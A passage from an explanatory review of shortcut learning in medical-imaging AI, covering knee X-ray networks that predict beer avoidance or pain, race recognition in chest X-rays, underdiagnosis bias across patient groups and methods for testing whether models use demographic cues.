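A radiologist might have noticed many of these problems by looking at the images. Sarkar, Bajwa and Saraon (2024) tested this in *Dataset Examination by Radiologists Reduces Learning Shortcut Bias by AI*, using public datasets from early COVID-19 studies. They chose datasets in which saliency maps had already revealed a shortcut, such as different side markers or the immature bones of children. Radiologists and data scientists then examined samples independently, without being told what the maps had shown.

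The radiologists identified shortcuts more often than the data scientists (p = 0.039). This result is preliminary and comes from a conference abstract that doesn't give the number of readers or the number of shortcuts each group found. The test included only datasets with shortcuts that a saliency map could locate outside the lungs. Slight differences in contrast or sharpness across the whole image would probably be much harder to see.

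*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes AutoQC, a free program for checking image collections too large for people to inspect in full. The AIX-COVNET collaboration, the group behind the Roberts review, built and tested it with images from 39 centres in seven countries. AutoQC standardises brightness, removes text and side markers, corrects rotation, crops empty borders and flags suspect images for a radiologist to review. It then produces a report that developers can use to look for differences between groups of images.

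AutoQC removed all text and markers from 88.5% of the test images and left some or all of them on 2.7%. The other 8.9% had none. In about one in 200 images, it misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as a marking and painted over part of the lung. It found only 34% of poor-quality images, mainly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels.

The team also found that only 56.5% of the files named the X-ray view in the description stored with the image, and that 2.9% of those descriptions would have misidentified a side view as a frontal one. A developer who relied on these descriptions to balance the views would make mistakes.

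To test whether removing text helps, the researchers trained networks to identify the view of a frontal X-ray. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when they removed the text, so it had been using the text. Networks trained on images without text performed well on images with or without it. This shows that the program can remove one shortcut, but this test didn't involve identifying disease.

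Cleaning the images can't fix a dataset in which an image's source reveals its label. Dack and Dai's networks could still identify the source of an X-ray from little more than the heart and lungs, and a COVID-19 model could also identify the source after AutoQC had removed every marker.

### Were any of these models used on patients?

The best-known candidate is COVID-Net. According to an Allen School article, there is evidence that several hospitals deployed it, but it is unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research. The article doesn't name the hospitals or describe any patient whose care was affected.

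DeGrave said in the same article that complete information about deployment was unavailable, but that it was "safe to assume" clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent". He reasoned that doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a PCR test and that hospitals worry about liability if they rely on a relatively untested system. His judgement, made in June 2021, was not based on a survey of hospitals.

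## Knee X-rays: predicting diet and predicting pain

The Osteoarthritis Initiative was a planned study funded by the NIH, unlike the first COVID-19 datasets, which researchers assembled in a hurry from sources that had little in common. The study followed 4,796 people in the United States, aged 45 to 79, who had osteoarthritis of the knee (a disease that wears down the joint) or were at risk of it. From 2004, participants visited one of five clinical sites about once a year for an X-ray of both knees and answered questions about their pain, habits and diet.

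Two teams trained networks on these X-rays and reached different conclusions. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans, to show how easily a network can score well on a meaningless task. Emma Pierson and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2021) trained theirs to predict knee pain, and argued that it had detected damage that the standard X-ray grade misses, especially in Black patients. Both teams used the same small network design, ResNet-18, and neither was testing a product.

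### Beans and beer

*Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports that the diet study used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 people. One network predicted whether a person had reported avoiding refried beans (AUC 0.63), and another predicted whether a person had reported avoiding beer (AUC 0.73).

Hill, Koback and Schilling attribute the scores to shortcuts such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. They don't believe that the knee itself shows whether someone eats beans. For a related conference poster, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), Koback, Hill and colleagues trained a network that identified the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed between centres, so the centre could help to predict either.

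The formula from the pneumonia study shows roughly how large such differences would have to be. With only two sites, a model that used the site alone would reach an AUC of 0.63 if 63% of the people who avoid beans and 37% of the others came from the same site. For beer, the figures would have to be 73% and 27%. That difference would be large for neighbouring American cities and even less likely across five sites running one protocol, so the beer network may well have used facts about the patients too. For example, men tend to have larger knees than women, so if more women than men avoided beer, estimating a person's sex would raise the score.

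When the researchers tried to remove the shortcuts by taking out the influence of the site or the X-ray machine's manufacturer, the networks used other cues, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as only marginally successful. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken, though the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove a network trained for another task uses the year.

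### An implausible target as a negative control

A negative control is a version of an experiment in which the effect under study can't occur. For example, a laboratory that tests blood for a virus may also test pure water. If the water tests positive, something other than the virus is triggering the test.

The diet study works in the same way. It uses the images and type of network that a researcher might use to predict a knee disease, and only the label is absurd. Since avoiding beans leaves no known trace in the knee, a score above chance must come from some other link between the image and the label. If the label had been plausible, such as the risk of a future fall, many readers would have taken an AUC of 0.73 as evidence of a subtle sign in the bone. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as writing that shortcuts make it "trivial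 to create models with surprisingly accurate predictions that lack all face validity".

Subtracting the bean network's 0.13 gain over chance from a pain network's score would not reliably remove the effect of shortcuts, because pain may be more or less closely tied to site, sex or weight than bean-eating is. A failure to predict beans would not have ruled out shortcuts in a pain network either. If bean-eating were equally common at all five sites but reported pain differed between them, knowing the site would help a network predict pain but not beans. The best negative control is therefore a label that cannot be seen in the knee but varies with site and patient group in much the same way as the real target.

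Hill, Koback and Schilling conclude that anyone who claims to have discovered something with a neural network needs far more proof than a correlation. Their warning applies less to a hip-fracture detector, because a radiologist can check the flagged X-ray for a break. Pierson and colleagues claimed a discovery that no radiologist could check that way.

### A grade that says little about pain

Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, published in 1957, which runs from 0 (no signs) to 4 (severe). A grade of 2 or more normally counts as osteoarthritis. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs* explains that the scale reduces joint-space width, bony spurs, hardened bone and knee alignment to one number, and that readers apply it inconsistently.

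The grade is a weak guide to pain. The Osteoarthritis Initiative measured pain with a questionnaire called KOOS, which scores each knee from 100 (no pain) to 0 (extreme pain). *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) used a test set from the same collection and found that 19% of knees with a grade of 0 had a pain score below 86.1, a standard cut-off for symptoms, while 27% of knees with a grade of 4 scored above it.

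Doctors have two broad explanations for a painful knee with a low grade. The cause may be outside the knee, such as stress or another illness, or it may be damage that the grade doesn't measure. The explanation affects treatment because knee surgery can't treat a cause outside the knee.

It also affects how doctors interpret racial differences in pain. Black patients in the study had pain scores 10.6 points worse than those of other patients, 97% of whom were white. They also had somewhat worse grades, but adjusting for the grade barely narrowed the pain gap. Earlier researchers had taken similar results as a sign that the extra pain came from outside the knee. Pierson and colleagues objected that this inference is only as reliable as the grade, which two British researchers had developed decades earlier in white populations.

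### Training on what patients report

Most knee networks learn to reproduce the radiologist's grade, so even a perfect one would miss whatever the grade leaves out. Pierson and colleagues instead trained theirs to predict each knee's pain score. They counted one knee at one visit as an observation, and used 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients for development and 11,320 from another 1,295 patients for the final test.

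The network also had to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the grade, which was meant to steer it towards medically relevant parts of the image. For each observation, the loss was

L = (Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

where Y is the reported pain score, Cⱼ is the radiologist's value for feature j, the hats mark the network's predictions, and λ sets how much the features count. The features were only targets. At test time the network received the X-ray and nothing else.

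The resulting score explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Both figures are low, partly because the questionnaire is imprecise. Hill and colleagues note that, at these ages, a person's score has to change by at least 20 points to be distinguishable from measurement error.

To measure how much of the racial gap each score accounted for, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted pain from race and severity. The coefficient on race is the gap that remains between patients with the same severity. They measured the gaps by income and education the same way.

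| Groups compared | Gap in pain, no adjustment | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9.7 (9% accounted for) | 6.1 (43%) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 points | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

The grade accounts for 3% to 16% of the racial gap in pain and the network's score accounts for 33% to 56%, and these 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

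Pierson and colleagues also simulated the effect on knee replacement. They counted a knee as potentially eligible if it was both severely painful and severely damaged. Measuring damage with the network's score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. But their cut-off for severe pain, a score of 86.1, was generous, and 38% of all knees in the test set met it. Hill and colleagues use the same cut-off for "symptomatic" and reserve "severe" for scores below 50, which only 4% of the knees in their own test set had. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how the two measures rank patients than of how many people need surgery.

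### Does a prediction from the knee mean a cause in the knee?

An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) presented the study as a definitive answer to whether the pain came from the knee. The reasoning in slides about the study on the National Academies website is that if pain can be predicted from an image of a knee, the pain is in the knee.

The beer network could predict beer avoidance from a knee X-ray even though beer avoidance isn't in the knee. The pain study therefore needs evidence that its network didn't rely on cues like those the beer network used. The researchers, who cite the work of Zech and colleagues on hospital recognition, did look for such cues.

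The researchers' best check for site effects was to train the network on four of the five sites, test it on the fifth, and repeat this for every site. On average, the network's score still accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade, and explained 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 10%. The network couldn't have learned the typical pain level of a site that was absent from its training data, and differences between sites can't help to rank patients who all come from the same site.

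The scanner is also a less likely shortcut here than in a hospital archive. Mount Sinai used portable scanners for its sickest patients, but the Osteoarthritis Initiative X-rayed its participants on a schedule, whether or not they were in pain. Within one site, the choice of machine was therefore unlikely to depend on pain. So although Koback and colleagues showed that a network can identify the site from these X-rays, the site probably explains little of the pain result.

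Weight, age and sex are harder to separate from the disease. A one-point difference in the network's score was associated with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain, which fell to 0.77 after the researchers adjusted for these three and for site, visit, past injuries, smoking, drinking and several other variables. The score also predicted pain better than the grade did within each of four weight categories. These variables explained 32% of the variation in the network's score, but that isn't necessarily a fault, because heavier and older people tend to have more damaged knees.

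Their heatmap is weak evidence. In the published example, the joint and its surroundings influenced the prediction most, but that can't show whether the network detected damage or the size and shape of the patient's bones. The bean network also came with saliency maps, which Fraser (2026) calls spurious in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*.

### The race cue

Networks can identify a patient's race from chest X-rays, and knee X-rays might contain similar traces. A pain network could then add a few points of predicted pain for each patient it classified as Black, only because Black patients in the training data reported more pain. Pierson and colleagues considered this and pointed out that the score still predicted pain after adjustment for race, income and education, with a coefficient of 0.83, and that it outperformed the grade among Black patients and among other patients separately.

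These results rule out a network that recognises race and nothing else. They don't rule out one that detects both damage and race. In the regression, the gap that remains after adjustment is

remaining gap = total gap − γδ

where γ is how much reported pain changes with each point of the network's score among patients of the same race, and δ is the average difference in that score between Black patients and others. The checks show that γ is well above zero. The share of the gap that the score accounts for depends equally on δ, and race recognition would inflate δ.

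Suppose two groups have equally damaged knees, but one reports 10 points more pain because of stress. A network detects both the damage and the patient's group, and adds 10 points to the score of everyone in the group with more pain. Within each group the score tracks pain well, so γ is 1. But δ is 10, so the remaining gap is 10 − 1 × 10 = 0. The score would seem to account for the whole gap even though none of the extra pain came from the knee.

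In the real data, γδ is 10.6 − 6.1 = 4.5 points. Since γ is between 0.83 and 0.94, the network must have predicted about five points more pain for Black patients on average. This calculation doesn't show how much of that difference came from visible damage.

To test the value of diverse training data, the researchers also trained a network on a set with no Black patients. That network could not have learned to link recognisably Black patients with more pain, yet it still accounted for roughly 20% of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on diverse sets of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average.

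Pierson and colleagues infer that a diverse training set helped the network learn to recognize kinds of damage that are more common in underserved patients. But the drop from 4.9 to 2.3 would also be expected if the networks trained on diverse patients had used race as a cue, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Even the 20% could partly reflect indirect cues, such as body weight, that a network can learn from white patients alone.

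The MRI results raise a similar doubt. For 22% of the observations, radiologists had also scored an MRI scan, which shows cartilage and other soft tissue that an X-ray does not. In this group, the MRI scores accounted for 2% of the racial gap in pain and the network's X-ray score for 52%. If the extra pain comes from structural damage, the MRI scores explained surprisingly little of it, given how much more detail an MRI scan shows. However, the researchers had reduced the MRI scores to ten yes-or-no variables, which may have discarded the relevant detail.

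So there is good evidence that the grade leaves out information about pain, but much weaker evidence that 43% of the racial gap lies in the knee. To apply the negative control directly to the gap, researchers could train the same network to predict something that differs between racial groups but can't be in the knee, such as household income, and see how much of the gap in pain its predictions appear to account for. A large share would suggest that a network can appear to explain the gap by recognising the patient's racial group.

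The choice of label matters here too. Reported pain is the right label for a program that estimates how much a knee hurts, but a doctor can learn that by asking the patient. A program that helps decide on surgery should predict damage that an operation could repair. Reported pain is only a proxy for that damage, because it also reflects causes outside the joint. Pierson and colleagues therefore replaced one proxy with another. They acknowledge that they don't know which features of the knee the network used or whether patients would benefit from decisions based on its score.

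### Replies and follow-up work

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, point out that Pierson and colleagues offer no causal explanation for their claim that the extra pain originates in the knee. Grote and Keeling focus mainly on the possibility that a network trained to serve Black patients better might be less accurate for white patients, which would fail the usual statistical tests of fairness. They admit this is speculative for the pain network, but argue that doctors could still use such a program if the final diagnoses were fair, since a doctor can correct for a known bias. Correcting this score would be difficult as long as nobody knows how much of it reflects knee damage and how much reflects recognition of the patient's group.

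Before they predicted diet from knee X-rays, the Dartmouth researchers had built a network to predict pain. Their 2023 study, by Hill and colleagues, followed Pierson's reasoning and proposed that the amount of pain a network can predict from an image sets a lower limit on how much of the pain is structural. The same reasoning would imply that the beer network sets a lower limit on how much of a person's taste in beer is structural, which is implausible.

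Their network used an X-ray of a single knee, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and explained 14% of the variation in pain, close to the 16% that Pierson and colleagues had reported. The result is therefore repeatable on these patients, but the X-rays came from the same collection, so this was not the test in an independent population that they had called for. A version trained to detect extreme pain, a score below 40, had an AUC of 0.78. Its accuracy was high, at 97.7%, because extremely painful knees are rare, but at the standard threshold of 0.5 it found only 5 of the 246.

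Hill and colleagues wrote in 2023 that cropping each image to a square around the joint had prevented the network from learning artefacts specific to a site, but they reported no test of this. In chest X-rays, Dack and Dai's networks could still identify an image's source after cropping to the lungs, so cropping alone doesn't guarantee that a network will ignore such artefacts. Four months later, three of Hill's team co-wrote the poster that reported over 95% accuracy at naming the clinical centre.

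## Race, sex and age as hidden cues in chest X-rays

Pierson and colleagues could not rule out that their knee-pain network had recognised which patients were Black. Researchers have studied this kind of cue much more closely in chest X-rays. Networks can identify a patient's race from the image, and networks trained to detect disease make different errors for different groups of patients. Researchers still disagree about whether the ability to identify race explains these differences.

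### Identifying race from an X-ray

Radiologists generally assume that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported for themselves. They used three large American collections of chest X-rays: CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR (from a Boston hospital) and one from Emory University in Atlanta. These are the AUCs for identifying Black patients:

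| Trained on | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The AUCs for Asian and white patients were at least 0.91 in every combination. Other networks, which classified patients only as Black or white, had AUCs of 0.96 on chest CT scans, 0.91 on X-rays of the neck and 0.81 on mammograms. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.66 in a collection of 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that that study's training method lowered the score.

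Their paper reports no experiment testing whether radiologists can identify race from ordinary X-rays. Many people believe they can't, and that may well be right.

### The search for the cue

To find out what the networks were responding to, Gichoya and colleagues first tried to predict race from patient information other than the image.

| Information used | AUC without the image | AUC with the image alone |
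|---|---|---|
| Body mass index (CheXpert) | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Disease labels (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build (Emory) | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The researchers also degraded the images to test whether the networks could still identify race. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR, although some bone may have remained. Networks usually scored nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Some still identified race after a filter had removed so much that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the pictures were X-rays. Blurring reduced performance more, lowering the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

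No single feature tested explains the result, though the researchers acknowledge that a combination of features might explain part of it. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which doesn't fit well with the other results. The researchers don't discuss this in the main text, and the cause may be a smaller training set.

The networks might also have inferred race from the scanner and its settings, which were suspected cues for pneumonia and hip fracture too. But networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location still identified race. Gichoya and colleagues also say that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged all their patients in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". They didn't test this, and Mount Sinai X-rayed its sickest patients on different machines from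 the rest.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reached a different conclusion using heart ultrasound videos. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were weaker and did not generalise well. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race by predicting known confounders that differ between racial groups. In chest X-rays, the high scores at other hospitals make it unlikely that the networks relied only on something specific to one hospital. But a confounder common to American hospitals could keep scores high in all of these external tests, just as the chest drain can.

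### Who is wrongly called healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had already examined the errors of disease models. They trained networks on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of all three, 707,626 images in total. One of the labels was "no finding", which means that the image has no positive label for any disease. The underdiagnosis rate for a group of patients is

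P(model predicts "no finding" | patient is in the group and has a disease label)

It is the share of the group's abnormal images that the model wrongly calls healthy. The study presents most of its rates as charts, but Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, give figures for a similar model on MIMIC-CXR. They set its threshold so that it called 20% of all abnormal images healthy. The image counts in this table follow from their percentages:

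| MIMIC-CXR test images | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal images | 30,256 | 6,891 |
| Wrongly called healthy | 5,749 (19%) | 1,723 (25%) |
| Normal images | 12,142 | 3,891 |
| Correctly called healthy | 9,107 (75%) | 3,113 (80%) |
| Share of all "healthy" results that are wrong | 39% | 36% |

The model's underdiagnosis rate is 25% for Black patients and 19% for white patients. If a hospital used the model to decide which X-rays doctors read first, a larger share of Black patients than white patients with abnormal X-rays would go to the back of the queue.

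In the last row, however, a "healthy" result is slightly more likely to be wrong for a white patient, because a larger share of the white patients' images are abnormal. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same kind of reversal for women and for younger patients. When disease rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot equalise all of these error rates at once, so somebody has to choose which one matters. The researchers chose the underdiagnosis rate because a patient wrongly called healthy may get no treatment, whereas a patient with the wrong disease label will at least see a doctor.

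In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The results for women and younger patients were similar in CheXpert and the combined data, but in the NIH collection the rate was highest for men and for patients over 80. The researchers caution that the test set had few patients over 80 and that the NIH admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

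In most cases, the groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random noise would have increased both kinds of error, so the models must be selectively labeling these patients healthy. Doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups, and the training labels come from clinical records, so the researchers suspect that the models amplify a bias in the labels.

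A shift in scores can produce the same pattern. In the table, the model misses disease in a larger share of ill Black patients than ill white patients, but it also correctly clears a larger share of healthy Black patients. Its AUC is 0.85 for both groups, so it ranks patients equally well within each, but a single threshold falls at a different point in each group's range of scores. Glocker and colleagues describe this as performing differently rather than worse. The distinction doesn't help a patient whose disease the model misses, but it matters for finding the cause.

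### Differences between the patients

One possible cause is that the Black and white patients in this test set differed in age and disease, which could affect the results even if the models didn't recognise race. The Black patients were about five years younger on average. Pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, appears in 26% of their abnormal images and 38% of the white patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusion was less common among the images their models wrongly called healthy than among abnormal images generally, so it may be easier to detect than most findings.

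Suppose a model can't detect race and wrongly labels as healthy 10% of images with an effusion and 30% of images with any other abnormality. If effusions appear in 38% of abnormal images from white patients and 26% of those from Black patients, the model's underdiagnosis rate would be 0.38 × 10% + 0.62 × 30% = 22% for white patients and 0.26 × 10% + 0.74 × 30% = 25% for Black patients.

Glocker and colleagues tested for such effects by changing the test set, as Badgeley and colleagues had done for hip fractures. They drew images repeatedly from each racial group until the groups had equal numbers and similar ages and disease rates. These are the underdiagnosis rates:

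| Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |

The gap disappeared in CheXpert and mostly closed in MIMIC-CXR. The researchers also tested the model trained at Stanford on the Boston images and vice versa. The groups' underdiagnosis rates stayed almost the same, which suggests the gaps came from the make-up of the test sets and not from something each model had learned at its own hospital. This second test is weaker, because two models trained on American data with similar labels could have learned the same cue.

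After resampling, the CheXpert model still detected a smaller share of pleural effusions in Black patients (72%) than in white patients (78%), as did the MIMIC-CXR model (80% and 85%). In CheXpert the AUC was also lower for Black patients (0.85 compared with 0.87), so a shifted threshold can't be the whole explanation there.

Resampling helps identify the cause of a gap but doesn't remove the harm, because a hospital has to treat whichever patients arrive. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when disease rates are not. Resampling also can't correct the labels. If doctors had missed more disease in Black patients, some of those patients' images would be wrongly labelled healthy, and a model that repeated the error would be scored as correct. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that only careful relabelling of the images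 would address it.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

A network that detects disease first converts an X-ray into a list of numbers (1,024 in Glocker's main model). Its last layer then combines these numbers into a score for each disease. The network encodes race if someone can work out a patient's race from the numbers, but it can do this without using race, which would mean that the racial information affects the disease scores.

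A network might reduce each X-ray to two numbers, u and v, that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and use u + v as its disease score. If u − v tends to be higher for one racial group than another, a second program could estimate race from u − v, which depends on the same two numbers as the disease score. But u + v and u − v are uncorrelated, so the disease score doesn't reflect the difference between the groups.

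Researchers often test for encoding by freezing a trained disease network, replacing its last layer and training the new layer to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues did this, and concluded that disease models risk using race in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues applied the same test to four networks, including two that had never been trained on X-rays:

| Frozen network | AUC for identifying Black patients in CheXpert |
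|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on white patients only | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random parameters | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs can't have learned to use race for diagnosis, yet it did as well on this test as the disease models. Similarly, Rahbar's untrained networks preserved information about the scanning site in brain MRI scans. A positive result is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race.

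Glocker and colleagues then trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. It identified race much better than the frozen disease models did, with an AUC about 0.17 higher on average, but was no better at detecting disease. In the network's internal features, the main differences between racial groups lay along different directions from the main difference between ill and healthy patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the ordinary disease model used race, although its effusion scores differed statistically between Black patients and others. They warn that their visual checks could miss a weak connection to race.

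### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested for use more directly. Most of them worked at Google. Their method changes how much a model encodes an attribute and checks whether its errors change too:

1. Give a disease network a second output that predicts the patient's age. Both outputs share all the earlier layers.
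2. During training, adjust how strongly the age output influences the shared layers. A positive setting makes them encode age more clearly, and a negative setting pushes age information out.
3. Repeat this for 25 settings, with five models for each.
4. Freeze each model and measure how accurately a new layer can predict age from it.
5. Measure how much each model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate vary with age.
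6. Check whether the models that encode age more strongly are also the less fair ones.

For step 5, the researchers fitted curves to the error rates and summarised their steepness as s. Performance changes by a factor of roughly e^(sΔa) over Δa years of age, so an s of 0.02 means a difference of about 22% per decade.

The researchers trained models to detect pleural effusion in the NIH images. Patients with an effusion were three years older on average than those without. They also made a biased training set by dropping images until the difference was 11 years, and a balanced one in which the ages roughly matched. The table gives the correlation between how strongly a model encodes age and how unfair it is, with the sign reversed from the paper's so that a positive value indicates a shortcut.

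| Training set | Average age difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | About 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11 years | 0.67 |

The method detected the shortcut that the researchers had planted, and found none once they had removed the link between age and disease. They then compared models trained on the biased and balanced sets that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of around nine years. Performance differed by 47% per decade of age in the models trained on biased data, and by 1.6% in those trained on balanced data. This is good experimental support for Glocker's argument that encoding an attribute is, on its own, weak evidence that the model uses it.

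But the same method also supports Gichoya's concern. When Brown and colleagues applied it to race in models that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert, the models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.47). Some alternative models were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the original's unequal errors were not necessary for its accuracy. This doesn't contradict Glocker's results, which concern other labels, because a network may use race for one disease and not for another.

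The test detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure the size of its effect, and its result can depend on a small difference in correlation. Brown and colleagues also tried it on a skin-disease model that was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. They did not count this as a shortcut because the correlation with age encoding was 0.18 (p = 0.07), but they did count effusion in the original NIH data, where the correlation was 0.22 (p = 0.02). Removing age information from a network can also remove information about disease, and overall accuracy fell in some of the effusion models.

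### When age or sex is legitimate evidence

Many diseases are more common at certain ages or in one sex, so a doctor who ignored a patient's age and sex would make worse diagnoses. Breast cancer, for example, is much more common in women.

A model can be correct to use age when it gives two patients with the same shadow on their X-rays different probabilities of disease. Suppose a disease affects 20% of a hospital's older patients and 5% of its younger ones, and the shadow is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones in both age groups. For an older patient, the shadow raises the odds of disease from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. For a younger patient, it raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%.

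At another hospital, the disease might affect 10% of patients in both age groups. The correct probability is then 31% for everyone with the shadow, but the model still applies the link between age and disease from the first hospital, so its estimates are too high for older patients and too low for younger ones. Even when a model uses age correctly, it can be unfair by the measure that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose. At the first hospital, a threshold of 30% would flag every older patient with the shadow and no younger ones, even those who are ill.

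Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of an attribute, such as age, that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The improvement has to hold in the patients who will receive the diagnosis. Their biased training set raised the average AUC from 0.88 to 0.90, but it did so because the researchers had discarded images in a way that made age a better clue to the label.

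A model can also rely so heavily on age or sex that it neglects what is in the image and, for example, misses breast cancer in a man. If a doctor then adjusts for the patient's age, she may count age twice, as in the hip-fracture example.

Brown and colleagues regard race, unlike age, as a social category with no direct effect on the disease, so any use of it is probably a shortcut. Glocker and colleagues are more cautious about a general rule, and point to research showing that fair predictions sometimes require information about a patient's group. For instance, setting a separate threshold for each racial group requires knowing which group a patient belongs to.

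### Corrections that fail at a new hospital

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the simplest way to equalise underdiagnosis rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that some groups are too small to set a threshold reliably, that the number of thresholds multiplies when race, sex and age are combined, and that racial categories have no clear boundaries. Equalising false alarms as well could require deliberately making the model worse for some patients. Brown and colleagues instead balanced the ages in the training data, which made their effusion models fairer without reducing accuracy.

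A correction that closes the gaps between groups at one hospital may fail at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which studied models for X-rays, skin images and eye images, using data that included six chest X-ray collections from around the world. One possible reason, suggested by the example of the two hospitals, is that a correction adjusts for the link between age and disease in the original data, which may be different elsewhere. Cajas and colleagues cite evidence that models containing less demographic information tend to transfer better between institutions. That would favour removing the information over adjusting the output, though Gichoya and colleagues, who tried and failed to isolate race in X-rays, doubt that anyone can remove it.

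### Large pre-trained models

Developers increasingly adapt large pre-trained models to particular tasks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found substantial gaps in such a model's underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR, including one of around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. As in the earlier models, groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. The gap could therefore have the same mixture of causes, and disease is much more common among the women over 80.

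Cajas and colleagues used 13 automatic detectors to look for sex, age and race in the output of seven pre-trained networks. Between six and eight detectors found sex in CheXpert images, but three of the 13 also reported a cue in artificial data that contained none. Without those three, between three and five of the remaining ten found sex in CheXpert images, and two or three found it in MIMIC-CXR. These tests measure only whether a network encodes sex, so even a unanimous result wouldn't show that a diagnosis depended on it.

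Large models may also produce gaps between groups through a different shortcut, treating one disease as a sign of others. *RoentMod* used an image editor to add one disease at a time to healthy X-rays. The existing models it tested, including two large pre-trained ones, then raised their scores for other diseases too. If one group of patients has more of a certain disease, such a model could give that group more false alarms for the others without detecting race or sex. However, some of the increases were probably correct, because the editor often enlarged the heart when asked to add something else.

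### Sex and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

Networks can also identify a patient's sex and race from brain MRI scans. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) investigated whether networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease rely on cues to sex. The same group had concluded in an earlier conference paper that such networks exploit both sex and race.

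The method compares three networks: an Alzheimer's network suspected of relying on cues to a patient's sex, a second trained for the same task on data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women, and a third trained to predict sex. The researchers divide the brain into regions and use saliency maps to rank the regions by their influence on each network. If the suspect network's ranking is closer to the sex network's than the balanced network's ranking is, the suspect network may be using the same cues as the sex network.

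The resemblance grew as the researchers strengthened the link between sex and diagnosis in the training data. They could also reduce the gap for the worst-served patients by weakening the influence of the suspicious regions during testing. They also applied the method to sex and pleural effusion in CheXpert.

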